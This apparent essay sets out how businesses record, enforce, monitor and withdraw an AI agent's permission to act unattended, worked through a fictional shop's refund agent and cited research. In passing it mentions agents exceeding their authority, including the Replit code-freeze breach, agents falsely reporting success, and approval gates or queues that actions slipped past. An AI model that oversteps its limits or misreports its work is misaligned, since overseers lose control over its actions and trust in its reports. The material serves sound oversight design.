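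The Profile also lists changes that normally invalidate it, including a new kind of work, a more serious class of action, the loss of an important control, and a model update that could alter tested behavior. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest reversing the default, so that a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information. That is a good rule for permissions because if a busy team misses the date, the result is some unnecessary review rather than an agent acting on old evidence.

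The Profile's minimum contents include open findings and accepted risks but not dissent, which is worth adding. One sentence from the person who disagreed takes little time to write, and whoever renews the permission can check whether the worry came true.

### The shop's record

The manager's record covers both sizes of refund, because the manager should give reasons for refusing permission as well as for granting it. The shop, names and dates are invented.

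| | Refunds up to $100 | Refunds over $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | The agent may pay these without approval | Refused for now; a person approves each one |
| **Limits** | One per order, 30 an hour, 200 a day. None if the customer mentions a bank or card dispute | The agent may prepare the refund but not pay it |
| **Configuration** | Model version, instructions, tools and payment key as tested on February 1–4, 2027 | The same |
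| **Evidence** | 584 proposals checked against order and payment records; 2 wrong (0.3%); true rate probably no higher than 1.1%; limit 1.6% | 1,960 approvals, mostly within three seconds, which don't show how often the agent was right. A check of 2,240 proposals is under way; limit 0.21% |
| **Accepted loss** | About $44 a day, or $141 if the true rate is 1.1%. A fault could pay out $3,000 in an hour and $20,000 in a day | None from unattended refunds |
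| **Remaining checks** | Neil Garrity has eight randomly chosen refunds from each day checked after payment | Reviewers see the order, the policy and earlier payments; Garrity plants wrong refunds to test them |
| **Decided by** | Joan Pike, manager | Joan Pike, manager |
| **Dissent** | Neil Garrity, bookkeeper, would wait another two months, because some banks take longer than three weeks to return money | None |
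| **Dates** | March 1 to May 30, 2027. Approval returns on May 31 unless Pike renews | Decide again by April 15, 2027, when the check and late bank repayments are in |
| **Ends early if** | The model, instructions, tools or key change; the daily checks find three wrong refunds in a calendar month; or the agent pays anything outside these limits | Does not apply |

*Not covered: emails and cancellations, which still need approval, and reading orders, which has its own record.*

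The expected loss is the test's error rate multiplied by 160 refunds a day and $80 per mistake. The hourly and daily figures depend only on the limits, so they hold even if the test was misleading. After seeing them, Pike might decide that $20,000 is too much and lower the daily limit.

Both mistakes in the test involved bank repayments, so under the recorded decision, a person handles those cases when the customer mentions the bank. Some customers won't mention it, so Garrity's objection still matters. If he is right, in the spring more of the 584 refunds will turn out to be wrong, and Pike will have the count of wrong refunds when the permission comes up for renewal.

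The limit of three wrong refunds a month allows for bad luck. If the agent is as good as the test suggests and the checker finds 80% of its mistakes, it would reach the limit by chance and lose its permission in about 3% of months. If its error rate rose to 1.6%, it would reach the limit in more than half of months.

### Where teams keep such decisions

Pike could keep the page in a drawer, but then the software and the page might soon disagree. One solution is to put the decision in a file that the software reads. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose keeping a company's working knowledge and its rules for agents in plain text files under version control, the system programmers use to save every change with its author and date. Each of an agent's skills has a file with a trust level at the top:

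- **Shadow:** the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- **Assist:** a person approves each draft first.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample.
- **Full:** the agent acts alone, and people audit the results afterwards.

A sales agent could be at "full" for judging which leads are promising and at "shadow" for negotiating contracts. The shop's agent would be at "autonomous-sampled" for small refunds and "assist" for large ones.

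Agents cannot edit the trust levels. Software that follows fixed rules may lower a level after a serious setback, but only a person may raise one. When an agent tries to act, the software looks up the level in an approved version of the file, so changing a working copy has no effect.

The file's history then shows who changed a level and when, provided the company requires signed changes and protects the files. It may not show why, because somebody can change "assist" to "full" without giving evidence or an end date. A team would need to add the other fields to the same file. The history is also hard to erase, and Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this conflicts with laws that let people have their personal data deleted. The shop's record should therefore link to its test results and leave out customers' names.

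Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested the design in a working company. Their plan for introducing it has a weakness that a team could easily copy. They would measure success mainly by how quickly a skill reaches full autonomy, checked against how often results get worse or people have to reverse a change. A sound decision to refuse a skill full autonomy would therefore count as a delay.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises programming teams to decide how much autonomy an agent gets for each class of work and to keep the decision in a versioned file. In its example, a team building an online shop lets agents install small updates to outside software unsupervised, because automatic tests and a security scanner check the result. Agents may build ordinary features alone but must ask about anything the specification leaves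 unclear, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. For changes to the login system, a person approves the plan first and reviews each step.

Months later, the team reviews the results. The updates have caused no incidents for a quarter, but two login changes have raised serious questions, so the team loosens the rule for updates and keeps the one for login changes. The example is fictitious, and Díaz and colleagues describe the benefits as predictions. The team would also need to know how many updates were made that quarter to judge how much the lack of incidents proved.

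Jarmak proposes a different document, the transfer-of-control record, which a team fills in for every proposed action. It lists the action, the level of autonomy in force, the reviewer's decision, anything the reviewer changed, the outcome, and any later reversal or incident. It also covers proposals that a reviewer rejected or never reviewed, because a log of completed actions would omit many of the agent's worst proposals. Pike's page records why the agent may pay refunds, and a log like Jarmak's would supply the evidence for renewing that permission.

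Only Jarmak's form comes with experience from real use, and that experience covers only related records, not the complete one. Jarmak's own agents may restart services without asking but need fresh confirmation every time they delete files or branches. This policy is saved in the settings, so each new session starts with it. Another file lists seven classes of action, each with a named owner and a note on whether software blocks the action or a person has to notice the problem.

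Writing the rules down didn't guarantee they were enforced. Jarmak audited an approval queue and found that scripts could bypass it because components were missing, and that the command that ran might not be the one the reviewer had seen. A separate check stopped working whenever a program it depended on was missing. Jarmak doesn't measure whether the policy reduced mistakes, so the clearest result so far is that a team should check whether its software does what the record says.

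### Rules an agent can follow

The limits also belong in the agent's instructions, where their wording matters. *DelegationBench* tests whether models know when to act and when to ask. In one part, three models applied a written policy to made-up cases. They scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over the cases where they should act and those where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. On 17 decisions adapted from a simulated shop's customer service, the same models made no errors and never attempted an unauthorized action.

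Models were much less dependable when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask permission. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 97.3% with a written policy, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of trials when it only had to judge a proposed action, but stopped to ask in 4.2% when it had to do the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less often when they had to use tools, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

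This is a good reason to write "up to $100, one per order" instead of "small refunds where appropriate." The people who labeled the scenarios also disagreed about many of them, so a vague rule would leave the shop's reviewers guessing too. Díaz and colleagues add that a standing rule should be in the instructions the agent loads every time. If it is in a file the agent opens only for certain jobs, the agent will break it during the others.

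The near-perfect scores come from three models and short, artificial cases in which the policy settled the answer, so they don't show how well an agent follows a rule through a long job that keeps going wrong. *DelegationBench* cites another benchmark, built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority, where agents exceeded it in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The code freeze at Replit was also an explicit rule. Clear wording should make mistakes rarer, but the shop still needs software that refuses a $101 refund.

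### How OpenAI documents larger decisions

AI laboratories make a similar decision when they choose whether to let staff use each new model, and then whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. In research, the model runs in closed environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, the public gets access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

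The model may be the same at each stage, but it has access to more. Once employees use it, that may include the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behavior and live monitoring. In the shop's record, a new tool or key is likewise a reason to decide again.

OpenAI bases these reviews partly on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky something is. Aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI would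 be hard to document as rigorously as an aircraft. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

OpenAI also separates evidence from the decision. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and one on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether to deploy the model. Crossing a threshold can therefore change what the company must do without settling whether it may release the model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI has since held back a version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

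This process has several of the record's fields, including evidence, remaining risk and conditions for moving on. It is less clear about who decides. According to the November post, the advisory group "may" review the company's judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The decisions also cover a whole model, so a business using Astra still has to make its own decision about refunds.

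Outsiders will test some of OpenAI's claims. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims, including one that no model has tried to undermine its developers' safeguards during internal use. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

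Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees its researchers talk to. Another of the groups, Transluce, can use only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements describe these limits, which make a favorable report less convincing. The four statements are still a useful model for a record because each is specific enough for somebody else to prove wrong, as "the agent got 2 of 584 refunds wrong" is and "the agent is reliable" is not.

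### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to log events automatically. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. A business that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must keep the logs for at least six months.

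An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An agent that only pays a shop's refunds would almost certainly fall outside them. Even where they apply, the logs will show only what a system did, so a company will still need its own record of who allowed it and why.

Singapore comes closer to asking for such a record. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, define which points require a person's approval, and make named people accountable. Singapore's financial regulator has a separate framework, which Hsu and colleagues describe as more prescriptive about controls on agents while they run than their own Profile is.

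In April 2026, by contrast, US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, according to Hsu and colleagues. Banks normally use such guidance to decide how to test and document the models behind loans and trades. Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion has made it harder for banks and regulators to discuss agents in the same terms. A bank is still responsible for what its agents do with customers' money, but it has to design its own form for recording the decision to let them act unattended.

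OpenAI's obligations are different because it makes the models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The evidence it lists for risk assessments includes tests, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. A shop renewing a permission should use the same mix, since three months of real refunds will reveal things that a four-day test could not.

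### Will it become paperwork?

Renewing a recorded decision may well become a habit too. NASA signed a waiver for every exception and still drifted, and a manager can renew a permission without reading it as easily as a reviewer can approve a refund. Díaz and colleagues say that, in their experience, a specification stays current if agents use it and tests check it, but decays if only people read it. The same should apply to permissions. If the payment software takes its $100 limit from the record, an outdated record will soon cause a problem that somebody has to fix.

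A team can test this in a few minutes by lowering the limit to $50 in a safe copy of the system and proposing a $60 refund. If the refund goes through, the system isn't enforcing the recorded limit.

### Will it slow small teams down?

If writing the record takes Pike three hours at $50 an hour, it costs $150. Ending review of small refunds saves about $125 a day, which covers that cost on the second day. The test cost $2,920, nearly 20 times as much as the record, and Pike would have needed it even if nobody had written down the result.

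Recording decisions takes longer for an agent with 40 tools, but most of the tools don't need a full page. Permission to read orders, or to do anything else that is cheap and easy to undo, can be one line with a name and a date. Actions without a record keep their approval step. Hsu and colleagues also propose software that would draft a Profile from a company's settings and documents, for a named owner to correct and sign. That would save time on the configuration, but a person would still have to decide how much money the shop is willing to lose.

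### Will it shift the blame to whoever signs?

Jarmak observes that after an incident, organizations often blame the engineer who approved the action or was on call, even if that person couldn't have stopped it. A signed record could make this worse by supplying a name. If a company has its most junior reviewer sign, the record protects everyone else from blame without making the agent safer.

Jarmak would assign responsibility only to someone with control, which requires authority, access to the relevant information, working tools and enough time to use them. If the person named lacks any of these, the company should supply it or name someone who has it. Jarmak would test this with the person's own login, since a demonstration from an administrator's account proves little. The dissent field also helps by protecting the person who warned against the decision.

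Pike has the authority to accept a loss of $141 a day. But when she tries to turn the approval step back on from her own account, she can't, because only the developer can change that setting. The developer doesn't work weekends, when the agent would pay about 320 small refunds. Pike puts off signing until she has her own switch and has seen it stop a refund.

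## Enforcing the permission and withdrawing it

Pike's switch has to work through software that the agent can't change or avoid, because the shop needs a limit that holds even when the agent misreads a complaint or a customer tricks it. If the developer only added a line to the agent's instructions telling it to pay nothing while the switch is off, the agent would probably obey, but the agent at Replit broke clear instructions.

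### A check outside the model

The software that carries out the model's requests can first check each one against a rule. If the request is for a refund, the software then pays it, holds it for a person to decide, or refuses it, and logs the request and the result.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such a check. A mandate is a file that a responsible person signs digitally. It names the agent, the tools the agent may use and the dates between which it may use them. It gives each tool one of three settings (auto, confirm or forbid) and can limit the tool's inputs and the number or total value of calls. A program between the agent and its tools compares every call with the mandate. If a call is within the limits, the program lets it through when the tool is set to "auto" and asks a person when it is set to "confirm". It refuses all other calls, including those to unknown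 tools or under an expired mandate.

No language model takes part in this decision. The tools accept calls only from the checking program, so the agent can't bypass it. An agent that delegates work to another agent can pass on only its own powers or narrower ones. To withdraw a mandate, the person signs a revocation. The program refuses any call if it hasn't received an up-to-date list of revocations.

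Some of the limits in Pike's record are easier to turn into rules than others:

| Limit on unattended refunds | How software can check it |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | Compare the amount in the request with 100 |
| 30 an hour and 200 a day | Keep a count |
| One per order | Look for earlier refunds in the payment records |
| None if the customer mentions a bank or card dispute | Search the customer's messages for words such as "bank" and "chargeback", and send any match to a person |

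A word search will miss a customer who writes "Visa already sorted this out", so the last limit will sometimes fail. Racioppi also acknowledges that rules restrict an agent's authority but can't supply judgment. A $40 refund to somebody who isn't owed one would pass every check in the table. Mandato is still being built, and the paper gives targets for speed and complete logging but no results.

### Knowing which agent is asking

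*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a similar check that already runs in a few private pilots. The design has five parts: finding out which agents exist, proving which one is making the request, deciding whether it may act, recording the decision, and knowing what the agent is made of. The agent must request permission before each action, and the software reads a kill switch on every request, so turning an agent off stops its next action. The software also keeps a signed log that a customer can verify without using the vendor's systems.

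The last of the five parts isn't connected to the others yet. The software can prove which program is asking, but Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that nothing establishes which model, tool descriptions or software components that program is using. If the shop's developer changed the model, a check like this would keep allowing $100 refunds because the old model had passed a test.

Racioppi's mandates name the model version and include a fingerprint of the deployed software. The shop can build a simple version of this. The developer computes a fingerprint from the instructions, tool definitions and model version used in the February test. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character in them changes. Before each refund, the payment service compares this fingerprint with the current one and sends the refund to a person if the two differ. This catches changes the shop makes itself,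 but not changes a vendor makes to a model without changing its version name.

Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Every action has to wait for the check, every agent needs an extra program beside it, and if the check goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Pike can lessen the last problem by having refunds wait for a person during an outage. The shop also doesn't need a signed log for outsiders. It can put its check in the payment service and keep the payment key there, out of the agent's reach.

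### Testing that a refusal stops the action

One part of Oswal and Cadeddu's own system was supposed to verify records, but for fifty days it verified none while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces no errors. A team should therefore regularly submit something its check ought to refuse, and confirm that the check refuses it.

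Even a refusal may not stop the action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval steps, cancel commands and time limits in six widely used software packages for building agents. None of the six stopped everything it appeared to stop. Five let a person approve an action beforehand, but when an agent requested several actions in one step, all five could let one take effect while another waited for approval. Suppose an agent asks in one step to pay a refund and to email the customer that the money is coming. The email can go out while the refund waits, and rejecting the refund doesn't recall the email.

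The fault didn't appear in simulated customer service, because the models made their changes one at a time. In tests designed to measure it with live models, it appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan then built a separate gate that every action had to pass through, and it blocked all the measured faults while adding about a millisecond to each change. The packages may have improved since July 2026, but a team can check its own with a few tests. It should take the results from the payment provider's records, since the agent's own report may be wrong.

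| Test | What the payment records should show |
|---|---|
| Leave a refund waiting for approval | No payment for it, or for anything else that needs approval |
| Reject the refund | No payment, then or later |
| Approve a refund and restart the software halfway through | One payment |
| Turn the agent off while it is paying several refunds | No payments after the switch reports that it has stopped |

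The last test matters because refunds may sit in a queue. The software might approve one at 4:59, Pike might withdraw the permission at 5:00, and the payment might go out at 5:01. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) concludes that the service must recheck the permission when it makes the change. In scripted tests for *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), software that rechecked before each sensitive step stopped all 112 operations whose authorization was out of date and let legitimate work finish in all 32 cases designed to test that. Software that didn't recheck stopped none of the 112. However, rechecking can't stop a payment once a bank has accepted it.

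A check that refused every refund would also do well on most of these tests, so the shop has to confirm that permitted refunds go through. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reviewers by giving them the same operation with and without valid permission. One small model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because the software couldn't read its answer. It let through 10 of 80 permitted ones. After the researchers fixed the format of its answers, it let through 71 and still stopped every forbidden one. In another test, adding a second reviewing model prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues warn that people who meet too many false refusals may turn the check off.

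Pike tries the same $60 refund with her switch on, then off. The shop pays the first and holds the second. A $101 refund waits for approval, as does a second refund on the same order. She then queues ten refunds and turns the switch off partway through. The payment records show four paid and six held, and she signs.

### When the agent or its conditions change

Hsu and colleagues give each Profile a validity window, after which it expires, and an invalidation list of changes that end it early. In their worked examples, the Profiles for a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts are valid for one month or until a material change. In another example, a vendor releases a new model version for a bank's payments agent. This change is on the list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the responsible committee sees the suspension the same day.

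A one-month permission would be expensive for the shop if every renewal needed a test like the first one. That test cost $2,920, and unattended small refunds save about $3,750 in 30 days. Pike's permission lasts three months, and by the end of May the daily checks will have covered 728 refunds, more than the original test did. These checks are quicker and less thorough than the test, but they cost little and cover live refunds.

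Hsu and colleagues haven't tried the Profile in the field. They acknowledge that it describes an agent at one moment and that agents can drift between checks. They also leave open which changes need a complete retest.

Khan and Kumar K S would lower an agent's level only if replayed tests or live results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. This avoids unnecessary interruptions, but a bad model could pay refunds until the results came in. The shop can avoid both problems by testing a new model before switching to it. It has 584 complaints with known outcomes, including the late bank repayments. It can run the new model on these in a day, provided it kept the order records as they stood at the time and nobody used those complaints to adjust the agent. Pike then signs a new permission before the new model pays any refunds.

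Evidence can also stop applying even when the agent stays the same, for instance if the shop starts selling furniture in May. In Shajari's November 2026 proposal, people list the conditions on which each piece of evidence depends. When a condition changes, the software that controls the agent recalculates what the agent may do, within a ceiling set by a person, and gives any new limits a new version number. It then rejects actions it approved under an earlier number, including those waiting in a queue.

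Shajari tested this with a prototype connected to a simulated stockbroker. In familiar market conditions, the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 alone. When the market became unfamiliar, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice trades, which needed a person's approval. When conditions returned to normal, it restored the earlier limits. In a separate test, an order approved before such a cut never reached the broker. As intended, changing the dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's authority.

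The evidence is 48 tests of one prototype, which show that the software follows its rules. The tests gave it the market change as an input. In practice, somebody has to notice the change, and the software can't respond to a condition nobody listed. At the shop, Pike can add "a new kind of product" to the events that end the permission, but the person who adds products to the website has to know about the rule.

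### Checking refunds after payment

The shop now checks eight small refunds a day, or 5% of them, and nobody looks at the rest before or after payment. If the agent's error rate rose to 5%, there would be about a 6% chance that a week's 56 checks included no wrong refunds. If the checker spots only 80% of mistakes, the chance of finding none rises to 10%.

The permission ends when the checker finds three wrong refunds in a month. At a 5% error rate, this would take 9.4 days on average, and mistakes would cost $640 a day in the meantime. Checking more refunds would reveal the errors sooner, but the shop would also have to raise the limit. If it checked 40 refunds a day and kept the limit at three, an agent as good as the one in the test would lose its permission in nearly two months out of three. The limits in the table keep such false alarms to less than 5% of months.

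| Refunds checked a day, at $1 each | Wrong refunds in a month that end the permission | Average time to reach the limit at a 5% error rate | Cost of mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 9.4 days | $6,000 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.3 days | $4,000 |
| 40 | 8 | 5 days | $3,200 |

Five times as much checking only about halves the delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. The times in the table assume that the count doesn't restart partway through, but Pike's record counts by calendar month, so two wrong refunds on March 30 no longer count on April 1. Counting over the latest 30 days would fix this, though it would cause slightly more false alarms.

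Pike might also recalculate the agent's error rate every morning. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one look, so someone who looks daily and acts on the first bad figure will be misled more than 5% of the time. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample and using a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often someone looks. It also warns that an automatic grader's error rate for one agent may not hold for another. If the shop used a model to grade refunds, it would have to retest the grader whenever it changed the agent.

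The checker may find more errors in the same time by reviewing suspicious cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect when an agent had wrongly reported success in simulated customer-service conversations. A simple statistical program flagged 10% of the conversations, and these included 72% of the false successes. The best language-model judge caught 13% with the same number of flags. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person reviews them but not if software acts on them alone. The shop should also keep its eight random checks, because flagged cases don't show the error rate across all refunds.

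Other signals may be faster still:

- **Rejected large refunds.** People still review 40 of these a day, and the same model proposes them. If 5% were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes, they would reject 1.6 a day, five times as many mistakes as the sample of small refunds would find. This works only if the fault affects both sizes.
- **Complaints.** A customer who receives too little money will probably write within days, but one who receives too much may never mention it.
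- **Reversals.** Garrity can count every refund that staff correct or a bank sends back. This covers all 160 a day, though double payments may take weeks to appear.
- **Volume.** Software can notice an unusual number of refunds within the hour.

Someone should also use the service as a customer would. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 other checks, all of which kept passing during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user found more of these failures than any other method did. The team began doing this for half an hour each week, and it still found more than the automatic checks. Pike could place an order once a week and report any problems.

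### Who may narrow and who may widen

Software may often narrow an agent's permission, but only a person may widen it, as in the designs by Weber and Taneja and by Larsen and Moghaddam. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks. An agent that fails too often on one type of incident loses authority over that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Shajari's software is a partial exception because it can restore authority without a person's approval, but only up to a limit that a person has set.

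Quickly narrowing an agent's authority works well only for some kinds of decline. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) compared two rules in simulation. The first lowers an agent's authority as soon as its score drops sharply and raises it only after three good readings in a row. The second waits for three readings in both directions. The simulation involved no real agent, and the score combined made-up measures of trust, stability and risk.

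In each simulation, the agent's condition was poor for 20 steps. When it worsened suddenly, the fast rule left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.8 steps, and the slower rule for 9.8. When the same decline was gradual, the fast rule left it with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps, and the slower rule for about 10. The fast rule responded only to a sharp drop in the score, so a slow decline almost never triggered it, however low the score went. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger for a low score but haven't tested the combination.

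The shop's limit of three wrong refunds a month will eventually catch a slow decline in the agent's accuracy. For sudden faults, Pike adds a rule that two wrong refunds in one day's sample also end the permission. An agent as good as the one in the test would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than 1% of months. If half of all refunds suddenly went wrong, the rule would stop the agent after the first day's check about 89% of the time.

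### What withdrawal costs

A false alarm costs the shop about $125 for each day that people review refunds unnecessarily. After two or three false alarms, somebody will also want to raise the limit or ignore it. Any such change should go into the record with a reason, as the original limit did.

A permission can also switch on and off repeatedly. If software restored it on the first of every month, an agent with a 1.6% error rate would lose it in more than half of months and get it back each time. Shajari suggests a waiting period between changes. Under Pike's stricter rule, the permission stays off until someone has found the cause and the agent has passed a new test.

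The biggest problem with withdrawing permission may be that nobody is ready to take the work back. People get out of practice while a system works well, so Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long they take to respond to a handover and to gain proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. At the shop, withdrawal would return 160 small refunds a day to the reviewers. At two minutes each, that is more than five hours of work a day, and the reviewers may by then be using that time for another job.

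Pike can sometimes withdraw only part of the permission. If the mistakes are all in refunds over $25, lowering the limit to $25 leaves about 70 refunds a day with the agent and gives 90 to people. She also plans to turn the permission off for one day a month and plant a few wrong refunds in the queue. The exercise tests both the switch and the reviewers, and it costs about $125 in lost savings.
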